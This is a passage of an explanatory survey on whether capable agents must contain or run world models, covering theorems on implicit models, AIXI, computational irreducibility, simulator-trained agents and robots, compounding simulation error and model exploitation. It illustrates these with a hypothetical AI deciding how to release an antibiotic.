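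In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) tested agents of that second kind. Their agents learned only *Q-values*, estimates of how much total reward will follow from taking an action in a given state. An action's value depends on the values of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, so the probabilities can be inferred from the values. Suppose the delivery robot values delivery at 10, getting stuck at −10, and the shortcut at 6 before any penalty for travel. If those are the only two outcomes, the chance of delivery must be 0.8. With more possible outcomes, several sets of probabilities would fit the same value, but the agent's Q-values for other goals, which reward the outcomes differently, narrow them down.

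Letcher and colleagues extracted an accurate model from an agent trained on only four goals, all concerning the position of a jointed arm in a continuous simulation. New policies trained entirely inside the extracted model were nearly optimal at reaching target speeds, which the original agent had never practised. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.98 between an agent's performance and the accuracy of its implicit model. This supports the idea that general competence and world knowledge develop together, although the tasks were small and the researchers needed the agents' Q-values as well as their actions.

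### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Real agents often randomise their choices and rarely see the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For randomising agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the lights and the horn would win half the time on every bet, which is always at least half the best achievable chance, and an observer would learn nothing from its choices. With a failure rate below one half, the agent must choose the likelier side more often than the other whenever the odds are lopsided enough, and the observer looks for the point where this preference switches.

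The guarantee is somewhat weaker for agents that randomise than for deterministic ones. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's formula gives an error of at most about 0.12 at depth 101 and 0.0093 at depth 10,001, compared with 0.075 and 0.0075 for deterministic agents. So an agent that randomises can have a less accurate model of its world, but not much less accurate if it can handle long goals. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also found much simpler bets that work, which compare an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. With these bets, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than in the original theorem.

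The result extends to partial observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The agent can satisfy them by wandering at random until it has made enough attempts, and only its opening bet requires intelligence. It may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes, since an agent that always sees the same thing gains nothing from knowing the true probabilities. It might also fail if the agent had to hurry, because wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy.

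Nayebi uses goals that refer to observations and reaches a more modest conclusion. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so good performance doesn't guarantee that the agent has the true transition probabilities. But good performance does require the agent's memory to distinguish histories that call for clearly different predictions. Nayebi's results also assume only good average performance over a set of test goals, not a limit on the failure rate for every goal. The AI with the antibiotic would have to distinguish a hospital where resistance is about to rise from one where it isn't, if its goals depend on the difference. It could do this with the wrong account of the biology, as long as that account predicted the same laboratory reports as the correct one.

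An agent may also not know which of several worlds it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must learn this from experience. Suppose the delivery robot works at two depots with identical courtyards, and nobody tells it which one it is at. The shortcut is safe at one depot and hopeless at the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible at both, its memory when it reaches the courtyard must differ between the two. But that memory might record only which depot it is at. Yamin and colleagues show that an observer can recover the local transition probabilities, at least approximately, if the memory also contains enough to predict the results of a rich set of further goals.

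### Models with gaps

Richens and colleagues assume one failure rate for all goals up to a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal, at least if its choices depend only on its goal and the present state. Small shortfalls can compound over long tasks. For example, an agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at each of 100 successive steps completes the whole task only about 37% as often. It is therefore unrealistic to imagine an imperfect agent whose failure rate stays fixed while its model becomes perfect everywhere as the goal depth n grows.

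Lu and colleagues instead ask which parts of the model an observer can trust. They test one transition at a time, using bets that depend only on that transition. If the agent does well on these bets, its policy must contain an accurate estimate for that transition, even if it gets other things wrong. In an example with goals of depth 100, their method limits the error to 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the original theorem. This advantage depends on a small failure rate, because part of their error limit doesn't shrink as goals get deeper.

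They illustrated the idea in a maze with 625 states, using an agent with limited experience. When they put a key and a door where the agent had passed their test, it fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper where it had failed, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. A superintelligence's knowledge might be uneven in the same way, with an excellent model of chemistry and a poor one of how farmers use antibiotics. But the AI couldn't use the test to learn in advance which parts to trust, because the test requires a reliable outside estimate of the true probability.

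An agent with a single fixed goal may have larger gaps in its world model. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that policies optimal for one reward function don't contain full information about the environment. This matters for a superintelligence with one final goal, which might not need to be good at any others. One reply is that an ambitious final goal requires many sub-goals. An AI that aimed only to cure infections would have to run laboratories, negotiate with governments and manage supply chains, and it would need to know a lot about each. But this argument supports only a model of whatever affects the AI's goal, which may be far from a model of everything.

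### From having a model to predicting the real world

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model for planning. An observer extracts the model from the policy, one transition at a time. The agent itself might have a vast store of habits that happen to be right for every goal, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it would have to run its model to benefit from it. The theorem therefore supports only the least demanding sense of "simulating the world".

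Knowing how the world currently responds to actions may also not be enough to predict the results of an unprecedented plan. Richens and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on agents that can adapt when their environment changes, and conclude that adapting requires strictly more knowledge than achieving goals in a fixed environment. Suppose heavy antibiotic prescribing and resistance always appear together in the same month's reports. An AI could achieve its goals in that world without knowing which causes the other, since the transition probabilities are the same either way. If a new law then restricted prescribing, the AI would need to know which causes which to predict the effect on resistance.

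The real world also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. Bacteria evolve, so the transition probabilities change. Once resistance has spread worldwide, there may be no sequence of actions that leads back to the earlier state. The bets require returning to the same starting state repeatedly, but nobody can release the same new antibiotic 50 times into a world where bacteria have never been exposed to it. An AI might still model such an event accurately from knowledge of similar ones, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

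Richens and colleagues also conclude that if general competence requires an accurate model, then training a generally competent agent is at least as hard as learning that model. Some real systems are too open, complex or unpredictable for anyone to learn a good model from the data available. In such domains, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long tasks it hasn't practised, so they infer that it will have to do some of its learning by interacting with the world, at whatever speed the world allows, rather than working everything out in advance. The AI with the antibiotic might get an answer from laboratory cultures of bacteria within days, but it could take years to learn how doctors and farmers respond to the drug.

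## Whether prediction requires running a simulation

An agent's choices can encode a model of its world even if the agent never runs that model forward. In 2010, members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued over whether a superintelligence would need to run such a model. In *Dreams of AIXI*, Jacob Cannell claimed that simulation is the core of intelligence and that more capable minds will simulate the world at ever higher fidelity. Richard Hollerith, replying in the comments, expected that after an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, "almost nobody will run a copy of an agent" to see what it will do.

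Cannell pointed out that engineers develop a new computer first as a rough idea in somebody's head, then as a series of increasingly detailed computer models, and finally as a physical prototype. Hollerith accepted this as a description of human engineering, but he blamed it on a shortage of people who can prove a program correct while they write it. A superintelligence would not have that problem. It would also usually need to know only a few things about a program. The owner of a banking program, for example, wants it to refuse unauthorised transactions, keep an audit trail and never create or destroy money. Checking those properties does not require working out every future account balance.

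### AIXI and Solomonoff induction

Cannell's main argument is that the best possible intelligence works by simulating the universe in great detail, and real minds approach this ideal as they become more intelligent, so they will simulate in more and more detail. The ideal he had in mind is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter (2003) describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*.

AIXI makes predictions by *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. This method takes every computer program whose output matches the data so far and gives each one a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose only two programs match a hospital's reports on resistance, a 10-bit program that predicts a further rise and a 12-bit program that predicts a levelling off. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the forecast is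 an 80% chance of a rise. If resistance then levels off, the shorter program is eliminated. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge on the true probabilities if those probabilities are computable.

AIXI adds actions to this. Each program q now stands for a possible world that responds to what the agent does. For each policy p, AIXI works out the total reward V(p, q) that the policy would earn in each world that fits its history. It then follows the policy with the highest value of

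Σ 2^−ℓ(q) × V(p, q)

where the sum runs over all those worlds. After each action, it discards the worlds that predicted the wrong observation and chooses again. AIXI therefore plans by running entire worlds forward, and Cannell went on to infer that we probably live in such a simulation ourselves.

### What an uncomputable ideal can show

No computer can run AIXI. The computer would have to find every program that fits the data, but some programs run forever without producing the next output, and no general method can identify them all. Hutter also designed a limited version, AIXItl, which competes only with agents whose programs have at most l bits and take at most t steps per decision. AIXItl's computing time per decision is proportional to t × 2^l. If l is 300, or about 38 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

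Cannell agreed that no real mind would use AIXI directly, but he thought practical designs would approximate it. However, the best method for an agent with unlimited computing power can be a bad one for an agent with limited power. A chess program that examines every continuation plays perfectly if it has unlimited time, but Hutter notes that it plays very poorly in a reasonable amount of time. Real chess programs become stronger partly by ignoring most continuations, so a more intelligent agent might simulate less per decision.

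AIXItl relies on proofs, much as Hollerith proposed. Each candidate policy comes with an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl keeps only the policies that it can prove never overestimate. Hutter notes that such proofs can show a policy is valuable "without explicitly executing" the slow programs that its value mostly depends on. But finding proofs can also take a lot of computation. AIXItl checks every string of symbols up to a certain length, which typically takes far longer than the rest of its work.

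Even with unlimited computing power, AIXI would not always act well. Genewein and colleagues explain that it earns the highest reward on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting more, but not the highest reward in each one. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of starting weights can stop it from ever learning to act optimally. For example, if it begins almost certain that any departure from a fixed routine will mean zero reward forever, it may keep to the routine and never discover its mistake.

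AIXI also stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so none of those worlds can contain it. A real superintelligence would be part of the world it was trying to predict and would have to share that world's limited matter and energy.

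A newer result challenges the first step of Cannell's argument. Earlier proofs of optimality in this very general setting covered only agents with explicit world models. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent called AIQI that doesn't simulate its environment. It uses its history to predict the reward that will follow each possible action, and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random choices. The paper proves that AIQI's performance eventually comes as close as one likes to the best achievable, provided that the right reward predictor is among those it considers. Its predictions might still encode a world model, as Q-values can, but it doesn't have to run one.

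AIQI replaces simulation with trial and error in the real world, which doesn't help an AI that has only one chance to release a drug. Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail when it learns from records of another agent's behaviour. If every hospital that adopted a new antibiotic then prescribed it carelessly, AIQI would learn from their records that adoption leads to bad results. An agent with a good world model could predict what would happen if a hospital adopted the antibiotic and prescribed it carefully. This ability to predict the results of actions that nobody has yet tried together is a better argument for simulation than AIXI is.

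### Understanding a program without running it

Cannell's second argument came from the theory of computation. No general method can predict the output of every program faster than the program itself produces it. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of the forecast, making the forecast wrong. *Rice's theorem* is a related result about properties of what programs compute, such as whether a program ever outputs a negative number. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

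Hollerith accepted these limits but denied that they matter much in practice. The limits apply to methods that must work for every program, and a programmer can choose to write programs that are easy to understand. As an example, he wrote a short program in the language Scheme that adds up a list of numbers. If the list is empty, the program returns 0. Otherwise, it adds the first number to the sum of the rest, which it finds in the same way. Hollerith had never run it, but he offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that made it run forever or give a wrong answer.

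He had good grounds for confidence. The program gives the right result for the empty list. If it gives the right result for all lists of three numbers, it must also do so for all lists of four, and the same reasoning works for any length. This short argument covers infinitely many lists, which no amount of testing could do.

A reader called wnoise nevertheless found an exception, a circular list whose last item links back to its first. The program never reaches the end of such a list, so it never stops. Hollerith then restricted his claim to lists that aren't circular, but noted that wnoise had found the flaw by thought alone. Running the program could not have proved that it never stops, because a program that is still running might stop later.

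The example also shows a weakness of proofs. Hollerith's reasoning was correct for the lists he had in mind, but Scheme allows others. The program printed in the thread also has an error that neither of them mentioned: it uses a function called "equal", but the standard Scheme name is "equal?", with a question mark. A single test run would have revealed this. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such slips, but any proof depends on its assumptions. Testing the real system can expose a false assumption, but running a simulation built on that assumption would not.

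Hollerith's argument works best for things the AI designs itself, such as software and computer chips, because it can choose designs whose important properties are easy to prove. It has no such choice with bacteria or farmers. He went further and claimed that a superintelligence would never need to run a program it came across, however complicated. This is harder to defend, because a system that evolved or that somebody else made may have no short proof of the property in question.

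Whether prediction requires a simulation also depends on what the prediction is for. Hollerith asked whether it isn't enough to know that a chess program follows the rules and wins. That would be enough for someone buying the program. But Cannell replied that with a perfect simulation of the program, he could easily build a better one that always beat it. An opponent who can find out the program's exact reply to any move can search for a trap, and a general description of how well the program plays is much less useful for finding one.

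### Irreducible systems and coarse questions

The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied *cellular automata*, rows of cells that all change together according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Some automata settle into repeating patterns, so a formula can give their state after a million steps, much as a formula gives the position of an idealised planet. For others, Wolfram argues in *A New Kind of Science*, nobody can predict the state without "going through almost as many steps of computation" as the automaton itself. He calls this *computational irreducibility*.

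If bacteria and economies are irreducible in this sense, even a superintelligence would have no shortcut to their exact future states, but it might not need the exact states. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to simplify all 256 automata by grouping neighbouring cells into blocks and looking for a rule that correctly predicts the blocks, and they succeeded with 240.

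One of these automata, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into groups of three and marked a group as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The groups follow a very simple rule, in which a group stays 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. An unbroken run of ten groups marked 1 loses one group at each end every time this rule applies, so it disappears after five applications, or 15 steps of the original automaton. Anyone can work this out without tracing individual cells, although the simple rule doesn't predict the irregular patterns that remain.

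The answer to a coarse question can also be too trivial to be useful. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 automata they knew had been proven irreducible. The only simple large-scale rule they found for it amounts to the fact that the pattern 01010 never appears after the first step. They found no simplification for the remaining 16 automata and didn't know whether any exists. Their results refute the claim that irreducible systems are always unpredictable, but don't show that every useful question has a shortcut.

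Physics has many shortcuts for predicting how a system will behave without simulating each of its parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule beyond a few collisions, but the temperature of the room hardly depends on individual paths. Similarly, an AI may be unable to predict which bacterium will become resistant first and still forecast well how common resistance will be in five years. It has to find the right level of description, which may be difficult, and there may not be one if a single mutation can change the outcome.

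### Mixed fidelity and surrogate models

Cannell's detailed proposal was more moderate than his slogan. He expected future minds to use "universal approximate simulation", a range of methods from detailed physics to statistical predictions learned from data. These simulations would model human minds and computers in more detail than the earth's interior. He thought simulating chaotic processes very accurately was always wasteful, since many rough runs would show the range of likely outcomes.

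Hollerith expected superintelligences to use causal models that predict the relevant parts of an agent's behaviour without predicting all of it. A rough model of antibiotic use is close to this. An AI that steps such a model forward by ten years is running a simulation in the basic sense, but it isn't running a copy of anybody. Cannell's claim that intelligence is simulation is plausible if it includes such models, but then it gives no reason to expect detailed copies of the world.

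They still disagreed about computers and minds. Cannell argued that a simulation of a desktop computer can ignore its molecules but must include its software to give more than vague predictions. He thought the same was true of people. If he is right, an AI would need something close to a working copy of a person's mind to predict exactly what that person will do. But the spread of resistance depends on the combined habits of many thousands of doctors and farmers, and a model may predict those combined habits without predicting what any individual will do.

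An AI can decide where to add detail to a model by asking whether the detail could change its decision. Suppose it is deciding how an antibiotic may be sold, and will allow an option only if resistance would still be below 10% after ten years. A rough model predicts resistance of 2% to 6% if only hospitals use the drug, and 5% to 25% if anyone can buy it. If the AI trusts these ranges, it can allow hospital use without adding detail. The range for unrestricted sale extends above and below 10%, so to decide about that option, the AI could model the habits of patients and pharmacists more closely and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

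A superintelligence could also use a *surrogate model*, a fast predictor trained to estimate the result of a simulation or experiment without running it. Suppose the AI has 10,000 candidate molecules, and a detailed simulation takes ten hours for each. Simulating them all would take 100,000 hours. Instead, it could simulate 500, train a surrogate on the results, use it to rank all 10,000, and then simulate the best 50. If training and using the surrogate take little time, the total is about 5,500 hours. The AI still needs simulations to train the surrogate and check its predictions. A surrogate saves the most time when the AI has many similar questions, and may not help with a single question unlike those it was trained on.

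### Forecasting the weather without solving the physics

Weather forecasting is a large real-world test of whether prediction requires simulation. Conventional models divide the atmosphere into cells and repeatedly solve equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. AI models such as GraphCast instead learn from past weather how the atmosphere tends to change.

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared GraphCast with HRES, the leading conventional model at the time. GraphCast was more accurate on about 90% of 1,380 targets, which covered quantities such as temperature and wind speed at different heights, up to ten days ahead. It also predicted the paths of tropical cyclones better and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single specialised chip. In 2025, the US National Hurricane Center began working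 with Google DeepMind, which built GraphCast, to evaluate a newer AI model for hurricanes.

These results support Hollerith's view that a good forecast doesn't require working through the underlying process in detail, but they don't show that prediction is possible without any simulation. GraphCast still steps the atmosphere forward one state at a time. It also learned from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists made by combining observations with a conventional physics model.

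Weather is also unusually well suited to learned prediction, because forecasters have decades of records and find out within days whether a forecast was right. The AI with the antibiotic has no comparable record of new drugs released worldwide. It could train a predictor on simulated releases instead, but the predictor would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

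## How AI systems learn inside simulators, and how the simulators' errors mislead them

AI systems already learn to play games, search the web and move robot arms by practising in simulators, and some of what they learn carries over to the real environment. These systems are far from superintelligent, but they show how much real data a useful simulator has needed so far, and what goes wrong when an AI searches hard for plans that score well in a flawed simulator.

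### Learning from recordings of a game

In the video game Minecraft, players dig and build in a large world made of blocks. Finding a diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and requires making a series of better tools. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent that found diamonds without playing the actual game during training.

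The team used 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their actions. It trained a world model to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and actions, and then trained the agent to imitate the players. The agent then practised inside the world model. It started each rollout from a recorded situation, tried its own actions and shifted its policy towards those that earned more predicted reward.

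Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It found a diamond in only 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before a diamond, in 29%. An agent that only imitated the same recordings, but started from a general-purpose vision and language model, made the pickaxe in 11%. Simulated practice helped most with the hardest items. Dreamer 4 therefore learned something in the simulation that imitation didn't teach it.

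The researchers also tested the world model by letting a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. But the model's predictions used only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

The model learned most of what it knew from video alone. When the team gave it the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions kept 85% or 100% of the benefit of having all the actions, depending on the measure of image quality. It also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in two regions of the game for which it had video but no record of actions. When it had no video of one of those regions, its predictions there were poor. A superintelligence might similarly learn a lot from records of events that nobody planned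 as experiments, where such records exist.

### Learning to search in invented worlds

Software is easier to simulate than most of the world, because a program's response is often just text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a language model that simulates computer environments. An AI agent enters a command, taps a phone screen or makes a web search, and the model writes the response the real system would give. The team trained the model on more than 10 million records of real interactions in seven kinds of environment.

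The team then used the simulator to train a search agent without a real search engine. The team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, each with its own database of facts, and Qwen-AgentWorld generated the search results. On a test of collecting information from the real web, the agent's score rose from 34.0 to 50.3. The same agent reached 45.6 when it trained with a live search engine. This single comparison covered only the first 60 training steps, so longer training might have changed the result.

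The simulator did better here partly because the team had instructed it to give hints in the search results but withhold full answers. The agent therefore learned to open the pages and read them, going from 2.5 pages per task to 4.0. With the live engine, where the summaries often contained the answer, the number fell to 1.5.

Qwen-AgentWorld is not good at predicting what a real search engine will return. When the team compared its predictions with real responses, the larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 overall but only 37.8 on search results. This did little harm because the agent needed to learn a skill, which it could learn from invented facts. The team even preferred invented facts, because simulating the real web might have taught the agent plausible falsehoods. But the AI with the antibiotic needs facts about the real world. Practice in a fictional country might teach it how to negotiate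 with hospitals, but not whether resistance will spread in a real one.

The simulator also needed a lot of guidance beyond ten million records of interactions. Without that guidance, when the team used it to train agents that operate software tools, scores on one test fell slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, and rose on another from 21.5 to 24.6. The agents improved much more, to 36.1 and 33.8, when the team gave the simulator a summary of each task's hidden state and instructions on how to respond. The team drew both from separate records of other AI agents completing tasks in real software.

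### From simulated robots to a real one

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained a language model to control a robot, using simulators that people had programmed with the laws of mechanics. The model takes in camera images, reasons in words and then outputs where the robot's hand should move next. It practised entirely in simulation, without demonstrations, and received a reward only when it completed a task.

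The researchers then connected the model to a real two-armed robot it had never encountered. The model had to lift various objects and use a set square to push three blocks into a row. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the same model without the simulated practice succeeded in none. It had completed about 75% of such tasks in simulation, compared with 60% on the real robot. This drop is an example of the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a policy learned in a simulation is used in the real world, though with only 30 trials some of the difference may be chance.

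The training used no data from real robots, but it relied on knowledge of the real world. The language model had learned about objects and instructions in its earlier training, engineers had written the physics into the simulators, and each robot had its own controller to turn hand positions into joint movements. The researchers also had to describe the robot in the prompt, and harder tasks succeeded only when the description was detailed.

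Other teams have built in less knowledge, with mixed results. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% on four real tasks, after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations of each and no real ones. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes policies trained entirely inside a learned model. For one task, pushing a T-shaped object into place, the team built that model from four hours of recorded play.

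All these teams could tolerate failures by the trained agent. When the robot dropped an object, somebody put it back, and the team learned how far to trust the simulator. This kind of trial and error would not be possible with an irreversible plan.

### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a simulation's estimate of a policy's performance can be from the truth. A simple version assumes that in any single step, whatever the state and action, the model assigns at most a share ε of the probability to the wrong next states. If ε = 0.001, for example, the model may give a machine no chance of breaking down today when the true chance is one in a thousand.

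Now run the same policy in the model and in reality, from the same state. At the first step nothing differs. After one transition, up to ε of the probability is in the wrong place. The next transition can misplace up to ε more, so after t transitions the total is at most tε. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, misplacing a share tε of the probability can change the expected reward at that step by at most tε. Adding up the H steps gives:

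error ≤ 0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2

The limit on the total error grows roughly with the square of the plan's length, so a plan ten times as long can have about a hundred times the error, although its greatest possible reward is only ten times as large.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual reasoning counts too much error at long horizons, because a model can't misplace more than all of the probability. They instead track the share that is still in the right place, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − ε per step. The table compares the simple limit with this tighter one for ε = 0.001:

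| Steps | Greatest possible reward | Simple limit on the error | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.95 | 4.79 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 499.5 | 368 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 49,995 | 9,000 |

The tighter limit describes something that can happen. Suppose a machine earns 1 point a day until it breaks down, and nothing afterward. It has a one in a thousand chance of breaking down each day, but the model leaves this out. Over 1,000 days the model predicts 1,000 points, but the true expected total is 632. The model would look excellent in a short test, because it would be right on 999 days out of 1,000. Under the theorem of Richens and colleagues, even a competent agent can have such a gap in its model, and here the plan is worth over a third less than the model predicts.

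These are worst cases, and a simulation's errors may partly cancel out. Frequent replanning also helps, but it can't undo an action. If resistant bacteria spread in the tenth year after the antibiotic's release, the AI will have needed a good ten-year forecast before the release.

If a simulation may misjudge any policy by up to E, it may overrate the policy the AI picks by E and underrate the best alternative by E. Lobel and Parr show that an AI that picks the policy with the highest simulated reward therefore loses at most 2E compared with the best policy. In the example, this limit is 0.09 out of 10 at ten steps, but at 1,000 steps it could be most of the achievable reward.

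### Why an imperfect model can be exploited

*Model exploitation* is choosing a plan because the simulation is wrong in that plan's favour. Suppose the delivery robot's model puts the chance of getting stuck in the courtyard at 0.04, when the true chance is 0.2. With a horizon of three, the shortcut scores 8.2 in the model and the main road scores 7, so the robot takes the shortcut, even though the shortcut's true score is 5.

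*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines this problem. A model is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The definition concerns the order of the policies, not the size of the model's errors. If a model overrated every policy by the same amount, its forecasts would be poor, but the best policy would still score highest.

The paper proves that exploitable pairs are almost unavoidable if the agent can choose from a large set of policies, including all small adjustments to how often it takes each action. If a small change to any policy makes it better in the model but worse in reality, the policies before and after the change are an exploitable pair. There are no such pairs only if the same changes are improvements in both the model and reality. The paper shows that all policies must then have the same ranking in both,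 unless every policy is rated equally in one of them.

Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the proof still holds for policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It also holds for policies that almost always take the same action in a given state. The paper's search for a simple condition that prevents exploitation failed even for a short list of policies.

The result is weaker than it may sound. The misranked policies might differ by a tiny amount, and the model's favourite policy might still be the best one in reality. The paper therefore also asks when serious misrankings are impossible. Let τ be the disagreement that the designer can tolerate. A serious misranking means that the model prefers one policy by more than τ, while in reality the other is better by more than τ. For this to happen, the model must misjudge at least one of the two by more than τ. Lobel and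 Parr's limit shows how long the horizon can be before an error of that size becomes possible. With ε again as the error per step, the result is:

safe horizon = ( 1 + τ + √( (1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε ) ) / 2

The formula assumes that the agent *discounts* the future, so each step counts slightly less than the one before. If each step counts 99% as much as the previous one, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 steps. With a per-step error ε of 0.001 and a tolerance τ of 1, the safe horizon is about 33 steps. The paper also gives a rougher rule that any horizon below √(τ/ε) is safe, which here means about 32 steps. To plan over an effective horizon of 1,000 steps with the same tolerance, the AI would need a per-step error of about one in a million.

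The modeller chooses the length of a step. An AI could forecast ten years of resistance in 120 monthly steps instead of 3,650 daily ones, but the shorter horizon would help only if it could predict a month about as accurately as a day. It would also have to know ε, the largest error for any state and action, including those that nobody has observed. Good predictions on past data can't establish that number. An AI could therefore apply the formula correctly and still be wrong about how far it can safely plan.

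### The robot that fell only in the physics test

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, November 2026) shows how exploitation happens in practice. It examines a published neural network that simulates ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The network takes the robot's recent movements and the commands to its joints, and predicts its state a fiftieth of a second later. Policies learn to walk inside this simulator in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds.

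Singh rebuilt the network and trained new copies on the only data its developers had released, 200 seconds of simulated walking. He used three of these copies as simulators to train walking policies, then tested the policies in a separate physics model he had built by hand. The developers' own policy fell in 1 of 80 episodes there, so the physics model was good enough to walk in. The new policies fell in all 80. The learned simulators had predicted at most one fall in 512 episodes for these policies.

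The policies trained in the misleading simulators had predicted rewards of 3.8 to 5.1. A policy trained in the developers' released simulator had a predicted reward of only 2.1, but it fell in just 10% of its physics episodes. The misleading simulators missed practically all of the bad policies, whereas the test in the earlier example was already useless if it missed more than 21%.

Singh attributed part of the problem to the 200 seconds of training data, which contained no falls and so gave the simulators no examples of failure. The policies' simulated states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from that data as those of the developers' policy. In those unfamiliar states, a policy could score well without being able to walk, and the training process rewarded it for the score. Similarly, an AI that learned about antibiotics only from hospitals where resistance never rose might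 treat almost any way of using them as safe.

Hafner and colleagues had guarded against a similar bias when they trained Dreamer 4 on recordings selected for successful play. They used those recordings to train its choice of actions but not its world model, so that the world model's predictions would not become too optimistic.

More data did not solve Singh's problem. He trained the released simulator further, for various lengths of time, on data from the physics model he used for the tests. All 18 copies predicted that physics better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. Yet 13 of them produced policies that failed, mostly by falling and sometimes by barely moving. These 13 included the three copies with the lowest one-step error. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to make the simulator produce a failing policy.

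One possible explanation is that short-range accuracy is the wrong measure, since only two of the 18 copies also improved at 100 steps. But Singh had trained another simulator from scratch on six million physics steps, and it predicted more accurately than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. The developers' reliable walking policy still fell in 39% of simulated episodes when he ran it in this simulator, although it hardly ever fell in the physics model. Prediction tests usually follow recorded movements, so they can miss the unrecorded things a policy soon does in training.

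The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground. All its data came from simulations, the final test ran in another simulation rather than on hardware, and the 18 copies came from a single original. Singh trained the policies only briefly, and even the best fell in about a third of episodes in later tests. He also found design mistakes in the simulators he trained from scratch, and his planned statistical tests could not settle which measure of accuracy best predicts whether a policy will walk. The audit does show that a simulator can become worse for training policies even as its predictions improve. It doesn't show that learned simulators are useless, since the developers had moved policies from theirs to a real robot.

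### Remedies and where they fail

A common remedy is to train several models of the same system, called an *ensemble*. Where their predictions differ, at least one must be wrong, so the agent can subtract a penalty from the reward of any plan that enters those states. Researchers call this *pessimism*. A stricter version treats every poorly known state as a disaster that ends the plan.

This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong, and models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. In Singh's audit, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but was a very poor measure of their size. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with 68% in a well-calibrated ensemble. A scale that far off makes the right penalty hard to set. In one of Singh's simulators, the penalty outweighed any reward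 for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated episode after a single step.

A pessimistic superintelligence could have the same difficulty. The world has no data on a new antibiotic, so a strict penalty might rule out releasing it. Doing nothing also has consequences, and although the AI may know more about them, they are not necessarily better.

Another approach is to keep rollouts short. The agent starts from a real, recorded state, simulates a few steps and uses a learned estimate of how much reward will follow. The simulation lemma explains why this reduces the error. But the agent then relies on the estimate to account for long-term consequences, and it learns that estimate from the same data or the same model. Short rollouts work well for walking, where a mistake usually shows within seconds, but not for drug resistance, which may take years to appear.

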